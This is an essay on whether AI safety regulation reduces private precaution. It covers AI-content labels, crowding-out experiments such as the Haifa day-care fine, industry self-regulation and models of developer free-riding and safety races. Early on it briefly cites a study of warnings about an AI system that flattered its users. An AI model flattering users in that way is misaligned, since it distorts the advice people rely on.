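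Laws that require labels on AI-generated content may make people less careful about content without labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested the effect of such labels by surveying 1,354 people about news-style claims with images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled images. People seem to have taken the lack of a label as a sign that a claim was true. Viscusi thought something similar had happened with painkillers, with people becoming less careful about products the rule did not cover. Whether the labels help overall depends on how many false claims use AI-generated images and how many use human-made ones.

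Certification labels have had mixed effects on people's trust in AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, but *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describe earlier studies in which labels did not increase trust. One proposed explanation is that a label adds little when people already consider a system trustworthy.

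Trust is also a poor measure of caution. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI system that flattered its users. Among 2,610 participants, the stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the system (by less than a fifth of a standard deviation on each measure) but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. A certificate might likewise raise trust without making people less careful.

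*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, provides more direct evidence of people skipping checks. Students' accounts suggested that they treated an "expert-verified" label as a substitute for checking the material themselves. This was fairly sensible, because they knew the tutor who had checked it. The danger is that the label stays when the checking gets worse, for instance because the tutor has too much material to read or an update has changed what the model writes. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A government certificate for an AI model would need a similar record, since developers often update models after release.

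A direct test of the argument would tell a random half of users that a government had approved an AI system, put errors in its output, and count how many each group caught. None of these studies did that. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that researchers nearly always measure how much people rely on AI, but often not whether they doubted or checked it. The paper also points to features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, as a way to keep users careful. These features have had more reliable effects than other prompts to scrutinise an answer. In the model, they reduce the effort of taking care.

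### Who has care to give up

When public protection leads people to take less care, the loss matters only if their care would have prevented harm. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes, and certification would remove 10 of them but lead the person reviewing the system's output to stop checking it. If the reviewer would have caught 60 of the 100, certification raises the number of uncaught mistakes from 40 to 90. If the reviewer would have caught only 5, certification lowers the number from 95 to 90.

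Many AI users are probably closer to the reviewer who catches five, as the staff in the Australian Copilot trial may have been. *Risk Regulation of Generative AI* traces the risk of false information to the way developers train their models. A rule that made the developer reduce those errors would lead to little loss of useful checking if the staff were catching few of them anyway. The loss could be greater with an accountant who can easily check an AI system's arithmetic or a programmer who can run the code. The public can do almost nothing to protect itself from an engineered virus before it spreads, so government protection would displace hardly any private precaution.

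Developers can do a lot to prevent harm, but the one in the earlier example has only $100 billion to lose, so it would pay at most a tenth of the $1,000 billion of harm it could cause. Its *s* is therefore 0.9 even without government help. A fine for neglecting safety tests gives it another reason to take care, although fines can also affect people's sense of duty. If the government could recover the money from the developer, a fund for victims would not weaken the developer's incentives, and might strengthen them if victims would otherwise not have sued.

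The closer parallel with deposit insurance would be a developer that expected the government to rescue it after a disaster because hospitals or the army depended on its models. Investors and customers who expected the same would have less reason to ask how carefully the developer tested its models. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law promises such a rescue. But the Samaritan's dilemma applies here too, because even a government that had ruled out a rescue might find it hard to let those services fail.

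## Whether rules weaken or reinforce voluntary restraint

Fines, payments and controls change people's incentives, but they can also make people more or less willing to behave well voluntarily. Economists call this second effect motivation crowding. In experiments, small fines have often weakened people's restraint. Companies seem to respond differently. They have kept their promises to police themselves more reliably where a regulator was watching, and the chemical industry's best-known self-regulation programme struggled without penalties.

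### A fine for late parents

The most famous case of a fine that backfired comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived after the 4 p.m. closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children, but the contract set no penalty. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks. Six randomly selected centres introduced a fine in the fifth week and dropped it at the start of the seventeenth. They charged 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

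| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16** | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| **Four centres without a fine** | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. The first is that parents had not known how the centre would punish frequent lateness, and for all they knew it might expel their child. The fine suggested that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the centre withdrew it. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they kept treating it as one when the price fell to zero.

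Only the second explanation involves a loss of conscience. On the first, parents had come on time because they feared an unknown punishment, and the fine reassured them. Either explanation could apply to a law like California's SB 53. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties. A developer that had been careful because it feared a much worse penalty might relax on learning the maximum, while one that had been careful on principle might start to see carelessness as something it could pay for.

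A larger fine would probably have reduced late pickups at the Haifa daycares, as Gneezy and Rustichini accept. The ten-shekel fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, while the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught went up.

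Some attempts to reproduce the day-care result have failed. Online respondents who imagined being the parents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and as often as before once it ended. They responded in the same way to fines for misreporting their taxes. People may behave differently when a real teacher is waiting, so these answers don't refute the original experiment. But that experiment covered only ten centres in one part of one city, which is not much evidence for a general rule about fines.

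### Firewood in Colombian villages

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, compared a weakly enforced rule with letting people talk to each other. They recruited 112 villagers in three parts of rural Colombia and put them into groups of eight. In each round of a game, every villager privately chose how many months, from none to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting wood earned the villager points but eroded the soil and spoiled the water for the whole group. At the end, they exchanged their points for cash.

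Restraint lowered a villager's own earnings and raised everyone else's. If the other seven villagers spent two months each in the forest, the eighth earned the most, 776 points, by spending all eight months there. Choosing three months instead earned that villager 124 fewer points but gave each of the others 71 more. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month. Eight purely selfish people would have ended up at six months each, earning about a quarter as much.

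At first, the villagers could not talk to each other and faced no rule. They chose about 4.4 months on average, so they were neither selfish nor fully cooperative. Nine of the 14 groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but faced a quota of one month. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and an inspector who found a violation took 100 points for every month over the quota. The expected fine was only 6.25 points for each month over the quota, enough to move a group of selfish people from six months to five.

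The quota worked only briefly. Average collection fell below two months in the first round, but by the last three rounds it was back to 4.13 months, about where it had been without a rule. The risk of a fine should have made even selfish villagers collect less. But in four of the five groups, villagers came to choose almost exactly what would earn each of them the most, so they had apparently stopped holding back for the sake of the others. The groups that could talk averaged 3.53 months and kept their restraint to the end.

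Average earnings in the groups with a quota fell from 403 points a round just before it to 366 at the end. At that level of collection, fines would have accounted for about 20 of the 37 points lost, so selfish behaviour reduced earnings by less than the full drop. Unlike the other four groups, the fifth became more restrained under the quota. Its members earned 641 points a round at the end, compared with 296 in the other four.

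Cardenas and colleagues had no groups that continued without either talking or a quota, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. They also had no groups with both, so the experiment can't show whether a weak rule would undo the cooperation that talking produces, as Taylor's theory that enforcement erodes cooperation would predict. Cardenas and colleagues thought that working with local organisations on a regulation might prevent the problem.

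### When incentives strengthen motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. Incentives strengthened people's better motives in 31% of the experiments but weakened them more often. The review covers games in which people can be generous to each other, which may exaggerate how often incentives weaken better motives elsewhere, because there has to be some generosity before an incentive can weaken it.

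A simplified version of their model shows why small fines are the ones most likely to backfire. Let *v* be the strength of a person's moral motive for taking care, *s* the strength of the incentive that a fine provides, and *k* the share of the moral motive that disappears once there is a fine. The person's total motive changes from *v* to

*s* + (1 − *k*)*v*,

so the fine makes the person more careful only if *s* is greater than *kv*. If *v* is 10 and *k* is 0.4, a fine worth 3 does harm and a fine worth 5 does good. If *v* is zero, because the person was never careful on principle, any fine helps. A company that tests its products only because accidents are bad for business has no moral motive to lose, although its engineers might.

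Crowding out can also happen while behavior improves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes analyzed an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. In some versions, whoever gave the most received a bonus.

| | What selfish students would give | What students gave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| **Low bonus** | 30 | 38 | 8 |
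| **High bonus** | 50 | 53 | 3 |

The high bonus removed most of the students' generosity, but total contributions still rose by more than 40%. People who depended on the fund would want to keep the bonus, though someone who cared about the students' characters might regret it. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm are in the same position as those who depended on the fund.

People respond to what they read into an incentive as well as to its size. In a German experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors sent money to trustees, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustees decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine if too little came back. For a given transfer, trustees returned less when an investor threatened a fine, and more when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Two-thirds of the investors made the threat, and those who chose not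 to earned 50% more.

Rules can also reassure people who want to cooperate but fear that others will take advantage of them. At Hokkaido University in Japan, Shinada and Yamagishi told some students that other players would be punished for not cooperating. These students cooperated more, even though the punishment did not apply to them. Because only their expectations of the other players had changed, the result is good evidence against the idea that enforcement always makes virtue pointless.

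### After the rule has gone

Some experiments support the worry that regulation does damage that lasts after the rule ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe one by Reeson and Tisdell, in which Australian students had to make a minimum contribution to a shared fund for four rounds. Contributions rose while the requirement lasted, but once it was gone they fell to 20% below their starting level. Meier found that Swiss students were substantially less likely to donate to a hardship fund after a semester in which the experimenters had matched their donations.

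Other evidence points the other way. In a conservation game, 676 Colombian farmers conserved no less after payments ended than they had before payments began. *In-kind Conservation Payments Crowd in Environmental Values* reports that, in a randomised trial in Bolivia, giving people goods in return for conservation strengthened their environmental values and support for government intervention.

Most of these studies are also too short to settle the question. A few rounds of a laboratory experiment can show that students feel less obliged to give once a requirement ends, but not that an industry would lose its sense of duty after ten years of inspections. Companies also have written procedures and specialist staff, which may remain even if employees feel less responsible, or may be lost to budget cuts even if they don't.

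### Inspectors and companies' promises

Evidence about companies is less controlled than an experiment, but more relevant to the question. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to self-regulation. Plants were more likely to follow through on that commitment when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if inspection drove out voluntary effort.

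Plants were also more likely to keep a promise they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is consistent with the benefit of close inspection, because inspectors can find out whether a plant kept its promise, whereas a threat gives even a plant with no interest in improving a reason to make one. The plants that volunteered without a threat may also have been better run, in which case threatening them would not necessarily have made them worse.

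Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked least well where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could make use of companies' better motives but could not replace enforcement backed by penalties.

After a deadly chemical accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry's American trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments for its members, with no penalties for breaking them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have adopted such codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe.

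These companies had good reason to act together, because an accident at one could damage the reputation of them all. But each could also leave the work to the others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified this kind of collective-action problem as a weakness of Responsible Care.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether pressure to conform would be enough to overcome opportunism. They found that opportunism could defeat even a powerful industry body, and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox's research sampled 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for plant size and products. Lenox pointed out that the industry's programme cost members little and had no way to enforce its rules.

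Responsible Care later became stricter. Writing in the trade press, Nick Basta describes mandatory compliance and auditing. He calls this evolution remarkable for a programme that some argue began as an attempt to head off regulation. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

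King's view of threats is easier to reconcile with Short and Toffel's results if we distinguish a threat to a plant from a threat to an industry. If an official threatens a plant, the plant can satisfy the official with a promise. But an industry that expects a new law unless its record improves needs its members to keep their promises, so careful companies have a reason to pressure careless ones.

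### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry went further than the chemical industry after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards, and by the end of the year the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They could see that another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them.

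INPO regularly sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and can recognise bad habits that break no rule. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to be open about problems. But it grades each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

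These pressures were not always enough. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before 1987, but the owner had not fixed the problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's senior management, and its two most senior executives left in 1988.

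The regulator's power made the peer reviewers harder to ignore. A manager who dismissed INPO's criticism risked having the NRC find the same problem later and close the plant, at great expense. In return, INPO could push companies to do better than the NRC's minimum, which is difficult for a regulator that works through legal requirements. Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer in the following decades. We cannot say how much INPO contributed to that, because every plant also answered to the NRC and had commercial reasons to keep running.

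### Four conditions

These cases differ in four ways that help explain why some rules strengthened restraint and others did not.

| | Enforcement | What the rule suggested | Could members punish each other? | What members gained from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day-care fine** | Certain but small | A price | No | More free time |
| **Colombian quota** | Unlikely and small | An outside order | No | More firewood |
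| **Responsible Care at first** | None | A shared promise | Very little | Lower costs |
| **INPO and the NRC** | Close inspection, with shutdown possible | A professional standard | Yes | Lower costs, but an accident could destroy the plant |

Strong enforcement helps because it outweighs any moral motive that the rule drives out. Enforcement can be strong without large fines. The American plants kept their promises better under close surveillance, and the Hokkaido students cooperated more when they knew that cheats would face punishment. A high chance of detection can deter the careless and also reassure the careful.

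A rule that signals distrust can provoke the people it applies to. In December 2001, according to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. More firefighters called in sick over the holidays, the commissioner cancelled their bonuses, and sick days rose from 6,432 in one year to 13,431 the next. A rule that sets a price does damage by suggesting that anyone who pays has done nothing wrong. Regulators can reduce that risk by refusing to allow some violations at any price. For example, the NRC did not give Peach Bottom's owner the option of paying a fee to let its operators sleep.

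When members of a group can punish one another, they can act on behavior an outsider would miss. Masclet and colleagues found that students contributed more to a shared fund when the others could express disapproval, even though the disapproval cost them no money. But peers can also misuse this power. In an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues with students from 16 places, some players punished the most generous contributors, and in many countries the average player ended up worse off than without any punishment. Competing companies have an obvious motive to misuse it too, for example by using a safety body to burden a rival. A regulator that can review the body's decisions would limit this.

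The remaining condition is whether the company gains from the harm it is supposed to prevent. A nuclear company that cuts maintenance saves money but risks losing a very expensive reactor, so it bears some of the harm itself. A chemical company can emit a pollutant for years while its neighbours bear most of the harm. Self-regulation is much harder to sustain in that case, because members lose money every day they comply. Frontier AI resembles both cases, since much of the risk falls on outsiders but a disaster at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them.

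### A weak fine that worked

Small outside fines worked in later Colombian experiments where all four conditions looked unfavourable. In a 2004 study by Cardenas, 265 rural Colombians played a game very similar to the one about firewood. Without a fine, they took 44% less of the shared resource than purely selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. The fine therefore made them more willing to hold back, as well as making overuse more expensive. Raising the fine made almost no further difference.

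Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report Cardenas's explanation that the fine worked as a signal, drawing the villagers' attention to how their choices affected everyone. Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas found something similar with 128 people from five communities. Cooperation stayed high while a fine was in force, whether large or small. When a group voted to reject the fine, its cooperation started high and then slowly broke down, possibly because the only way left to get back at a selfish neighbour was to stop cooperating too.

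These results show that the four conditions are a rough guide, not a test that a rule has to pass. A weak penalty need not do harm. The model allows for this if *k* is negative, meaning that the fine adds to the moral motive instead of removing part of it. It is hard to know in advance which will happen. In the 2004 study, the experimenters announced the level of use that was best for the group, which may have helped. But the quota in the earlier experiment was also set at the best level, and only one group in five responded well to it.

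Whether a rule weakens or reinforces voluntary restraint may depend partly on how it is made. Tyran and Feld found that mild penalties had no significant effect on Swiss students' contributions to a shared fund when the experimenters imposed them, but that students complied much better when they had voted for the same penalties. Developers might likewise feel more bound by a safety standard they helped write. But they would also have a chance to weaken it, which the students had little reason to do because they would suffer themselves if the fund ran short.

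## How a safety rule can shift effort among and within AI companies

Most AI products involve more than one company, so a rule that makes one company more careful can make another less careful. Effort can also shift within a company if the people who look for dangers have to spend their time on legally required checks instead. Private effort then falls because of where the rule directs it, even if nobody has lost their sense of duty. The remedy is usually a better-aimed rule, although there is also a case for letting companies choose whether to make binding safety commitments.

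### One company builds the model and another adapts it

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a general developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The two companies share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026.

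Let *x* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *y* the level of the finished product, so that the specialist adds *y* − *x*. If the developer takes a share *δ* of the revenue, its payoff is

*δry* − *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup>,

and the specialist's payoff is

(1 − *δ*)*ry* − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*y* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> determine how expensive safety is for each company. The squared terms make each improvement cost more than the last. The developer moves first. Either company can withdraw if it expects to lose money, in which case neither earns anything.

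Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1. Suppose the companies also split the revenue equally. Without rules, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.1875.

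Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing in safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49<sup>2</sup> = 0.0049, which is still slightly better than not taking part.

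Without the rule, investing nothing would have been a mistake for the developer, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The rule guarantees that the specialist will fill the gap. Laufer, quoted in Yildirim's *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026), calls this free-riding.

The same formulas show what other minimums would do:

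| Minimum level of safety | Developer reaches | Specialist adds | Product reaches | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **0.49 for the specialist** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **0.6 for the specialist** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| **0.5 for the developer** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| **0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

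With an equal split, a minimum that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product becomes a quarter less safe. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as it did without the rule. Any minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer. At 0.6, for example, the product is safer even though the developer puts in only about a fifth of the effort it would without a rule, just enough to keep the specialist from walking away. As with the inspectors and the company that relaxed, a large fall in one party's effort does not by itself show that the public is worse off.

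The developer stops investing altogether only because the revenue split is fixed. In the paper's version of the example, the companies renegotiate once they know the rule and choose the split with the highest combined payoff. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, but the product still reaches only 0.49. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits. Some rules backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

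### Minimums for both companies

When rules require the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1, the product is twice as safe as it was without rules, and each company earns a third more. The companies could have chosen these levels without a rule, but neither could trust the other to do so. Suppose the developer invests 0.5 because the specialist has promised to add another 0.5. Once the developer has invested, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25, which raises its earnings from 0.25 to 0.313. The developer would then earn only 0.125, so a developer that expects this never invests the 0.5.

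This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rule solves it by making both promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation. Just Security gave a less flattering explanation, that the biggest companies want to raise their competitors' costs, and both could be true.

A token minimum for the developer would not be enough. If the developer had to reach 0.1 and the specialist 0.49, the developer would do exactly what the law required and earn 0.235, and the product's safety would still stop at 0.49. A strict minimum for the specialist alone could produce a very safe product. If the specialist had to reach 1 and the developer had no minimum, the developer would invest about 0.29 and the specialist would make up the rest. But the specialist would earn nothing, and it would drop out if its costs were slightly higher than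 expected.

### How far the result applies to real laws

A rule can backfire in this way only if companies would have invested in safety without it. In the model they would, because a safer product earns more. Customers probably will pay more for software that summarises medical notes accurately, but they have much less reason to pay for protecting outsiders from a biological weapon. A rule against the second risk therefore has little private effort to displace, so the model raises more concern about rules on everyday faults than about rules on catastrophic harm to outsiders.

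The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, a specialist may be unable to find or repair a weakness in the developer's AI. Laufer says in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a 2026 Fast Company Middle East article about the research, that an application company cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying AI model. This limitation could discourage free-riding, since a developer that did too little would leave the specialist with nothing it could legally sell. But if the regulator tests only what the specialist can measure, the product could pass with the weakness still in it.

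The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors. A specialist that could choose among several developers might refuse to buy from one that had cut its testing. The proofs also assume that costs have a particular shape, though Laufer and colleagues expect similar results with others, and that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply. Laufer and colleagues call a rule "weak" if it sets a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. A demanding rule that nobody enforces is not weak in this sense. A legislature would struggle to know whether its rule was weak, because it cannot see what the companies would have done without the rule.

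Laufer warns that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. It does give them a reason to ask whom a rule leaves out. California's and New York's frontier AI laws put their main duties on developers, and in the model a rule for the developer alone never backfires. But neither law sets a level of safety that developers must reach, so the model fits them only loosely. The European Union has duties for both kinds of company, though many of those for particular uses do not apply yet.

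The United States could move closer to the case where a safety rule backfires if Congress passed the draft bill overriding state laws on AI model development. If the federal framework required little of developers, they could leave more of the safety work to customers such as hospitals and banks, which would still have to meet their own industries' standards.

The research finds that a weak minimum can be worse than none when it falls wholly or mainly on the specialist. Yildirim's headline goes further than this, since the research does not find that weak regulation is generally worse than none. The result is some of the clearest theoretical support for the claim that a safety rule can reduce private effort by more than it adds. But the developer in the model relies on another company's legal duty, not on government inspectors or a rescue, and giving the developer its own duty solves the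 problem.

### Safety staff and outdated checks

Shifts of effort within a company are harder for outsiders to see. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, illustrates one with a short story. Alice works on an AI company's safety team. A government agency is holding up the company's new model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising some faces, such as those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters and worries much more about capabilities that the standard checks may have missed. Everyone knows the rules are out of date, because Congress passed them before an important technical advance. Her manager tells her to work only on getting the agency's approval or lose her job.

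The post presents its stories as patterns, not predictions. But according to the post, real cases will probably be far more common than the dialogue suggests, and only somewhat better hidden. As a comparison, it mentions institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. Researchers often complain that these boards take up their time with paperwork for harmless studies.

A company could avoid the problem by hiring more people, so the argument depends on staff or money being scarce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety researcher finds three serious faults a year when free to choose what to study, and one when carrying out legally required checks. A careful company with ten researchers finds 30 faults a year. If a new law requires checks that take up four of them, and the company hires nobody, the total falls to 22 and the company becomes less safe. The same law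 would make a careless company with no safety researchers safer, because it would have to hire four, who would find four faults a year.

Alice's story is weaker evidence than it appears. She had already spent two months on her concern, and a colleague another month, without finding anything dangerous. The manager's boss had been losing patience for weeks. Without the agency, the company might well have stopped her work anyway and released the model sooner. The fair comparison is with the work the company would otherwise have allowed, which may be much less than its staff wanted to do.

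Aviation is an obvious objection to 1a3orn's argument. The law requires aircraft makers and airlines to carry out a huge number of checks, yet flying on a scheduled airline is very safe. If legally required checks generally drew experts away from the real dangers, we would expect aviation to have a much worse record.

Decades of crashes have given aviation regulators a good idea of which checks prevent deaths. AI has no comparable record, and its experts do not agree on what to check. According to 1a3orn, there are nearly as many theories of what AI safety should look like as AI safety theorists. A legislature that wrote one of those theories into a detailed checklist could easily pick the wrong one.

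This answer is a persuasive objection to detailed checklists, but not to every duty. Aviation has a record of its accidents partly because airlines have to report them and investigators publish their findings. Requiring companies to report AI incidents takes some staff time, but it can build a similar record.

California's SB 53 is fairly well protected against the problem in Alice's story. Large developers can revise their safety frameworks when a new technique makes the old tests obsolete, and they can afford to hire people for the required paperwork. The risk would grow if California adopted the governor's recommendations for baseline standards, or if New York's new office used its power to write detailed rules. A company could help settle whether safety rules shift effort by publishing how its safety researchers divided their time before and after a new rule.

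Regulation may also reduce safety work outside the big AI companies, leaving most of what remains to the companies it was supposed to check. In another of 1a3orn's stories, an agency repeatedly refuses a small group's request for computing power for a harmless experiment to understand how AI models work. It approves requests from large AI companies and defence contractors, whose plans fit its forms. In a third story, a licensing law ends open-source AI, and with it the safety research of people who had been free to examine and modify the models. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law imposes such licences or limits on computing power on researchers.

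### What weak rules can still do

A rule that doesn't require a safer product can still be useful, because it can give outsiders information. Some supporters of strong regulation, however, see little value in weak rules. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) calls weak regulation "as bad as none" in its subtitle.

If companies have to publish their test results, and employees can report dangers without losing their jobs, outsiders are more likely to hear about alarming behaviour while there is still time to act. A government that knows which companies can build the most capable models is also better placed to restrain them later. Laufer and colleagues' model does not include these benefits, because in it a rule only sets a minimum.

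Weak rules can also do harm. Legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and lose interest in anything stronger. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to promise less by making the framework vague. The loss of voluntary effort would be greater if the company had made firm promises and kept them than if it had been ready to drop them whenever they became inconvenient.

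Weak rules may or may not lead to strong ones. California followed SB 53 with two laws on independent checks, and its governor now wants much stronger powers, so the state does not seem to have lost interest after its first law. But growing alarm about AI could have produced all of these measures without the first causing the rest.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Penalties can be too broad as well as too weak. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which punishing every team that takes risks can leave the teams worse off. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams benefit from skipping precautions, but here they gain speed.

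Two teams compete for a prize over many rounds. In each round, a safe team pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. If both teams behave the same way, they share the prize. Otherwise, the unsafe team wins all of it. But an unsafe winner has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

Han and colleagues use a prize worth 100 per round at the safe speed, and set *s* at 1.5. Leaving out the small costs and income along the way, two safe teams earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner, so they earn 75 each per round if there is no disaster, and a lone unsafe team earns 150. Allowing for the risk of disaster gives these average payoffs:

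| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | One unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| **50%** | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| **90%** | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 20% risk, both teams do better if both skip the precautions. At 50%, both do better if both take them, but each can gain by skipping them while its rival is safe. At 90%, a team no longer gains by doing that. The teams are collectively better off taking the risk when its probability, *p*, is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. Han and colleagues find that teams that copy their more successful rivals will tend to become safe only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. The teams need somebody to make them behave safely only when *p* is between these two figures.

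A penalty for all unsafe behaviour helps in that middle range but does harm when the risk is low. At a 20% risk, a penalty strong enough to make both teams act safely would cut their earnings from 60 to 50 each. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only teams in dangerous races, but it would need to know the risk and the speed of development in advance. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that these are hardest to know when a technology is new.

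Han and colleagues propose letting each team choose, before the race, whether to commit to safety. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept. If one team then breaks it, the other team or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows the violator down. A team that imposes the penalty itself may slow down too. A team that refuses to commit can take risks without penalty.

To test this, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams. Some teams committed falsely, hoping to exploit a rival that kept its word. Others committed honestly but free-rode by leaving the punishing to others. Teams tended to copy the strategies that earned the most. Han and colleagues report that, in a short race, commitments backed by penalties led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk. When the risk was low, teams remained free to innovate. When it was in the middle range,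 commitments produced more safety than punishment alone.

This result supports private responsibility, but only with enforcement. It fits the history of Responsible Care, whose members made promises that nobody could enforce. The other team can punish a cheat without a government's help, but it may choose not to if that means slowing itself down.

The model is hard to apply to frontier AI mainly because it assumes a disaster harms only the unsafe team, which loses its winnings. Han and colleagues call risk-taking socially beneficial, but they count only the teams' payoffs. Suppose that at a 20% risk, a disaster would also do harm worth 150 per round to outsiders. Two unsafe teams would together earn 120 but impose an expected harm of 30 on outsiders, for a net benefit of 90. Two safe teams would produce 100, so the penalty that seemed excessive would be justified.

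Letting teams refuse an agreement is also riskier when outsiders could be harmed. In the main version of the model, honest teams that fail to reach an agreement take risks too, so one team's refusal exposes the public to two unsafe teams. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a version where honest teams stay safe even without an agreement, but the team that refused still faces no penalty for the risks it takes.

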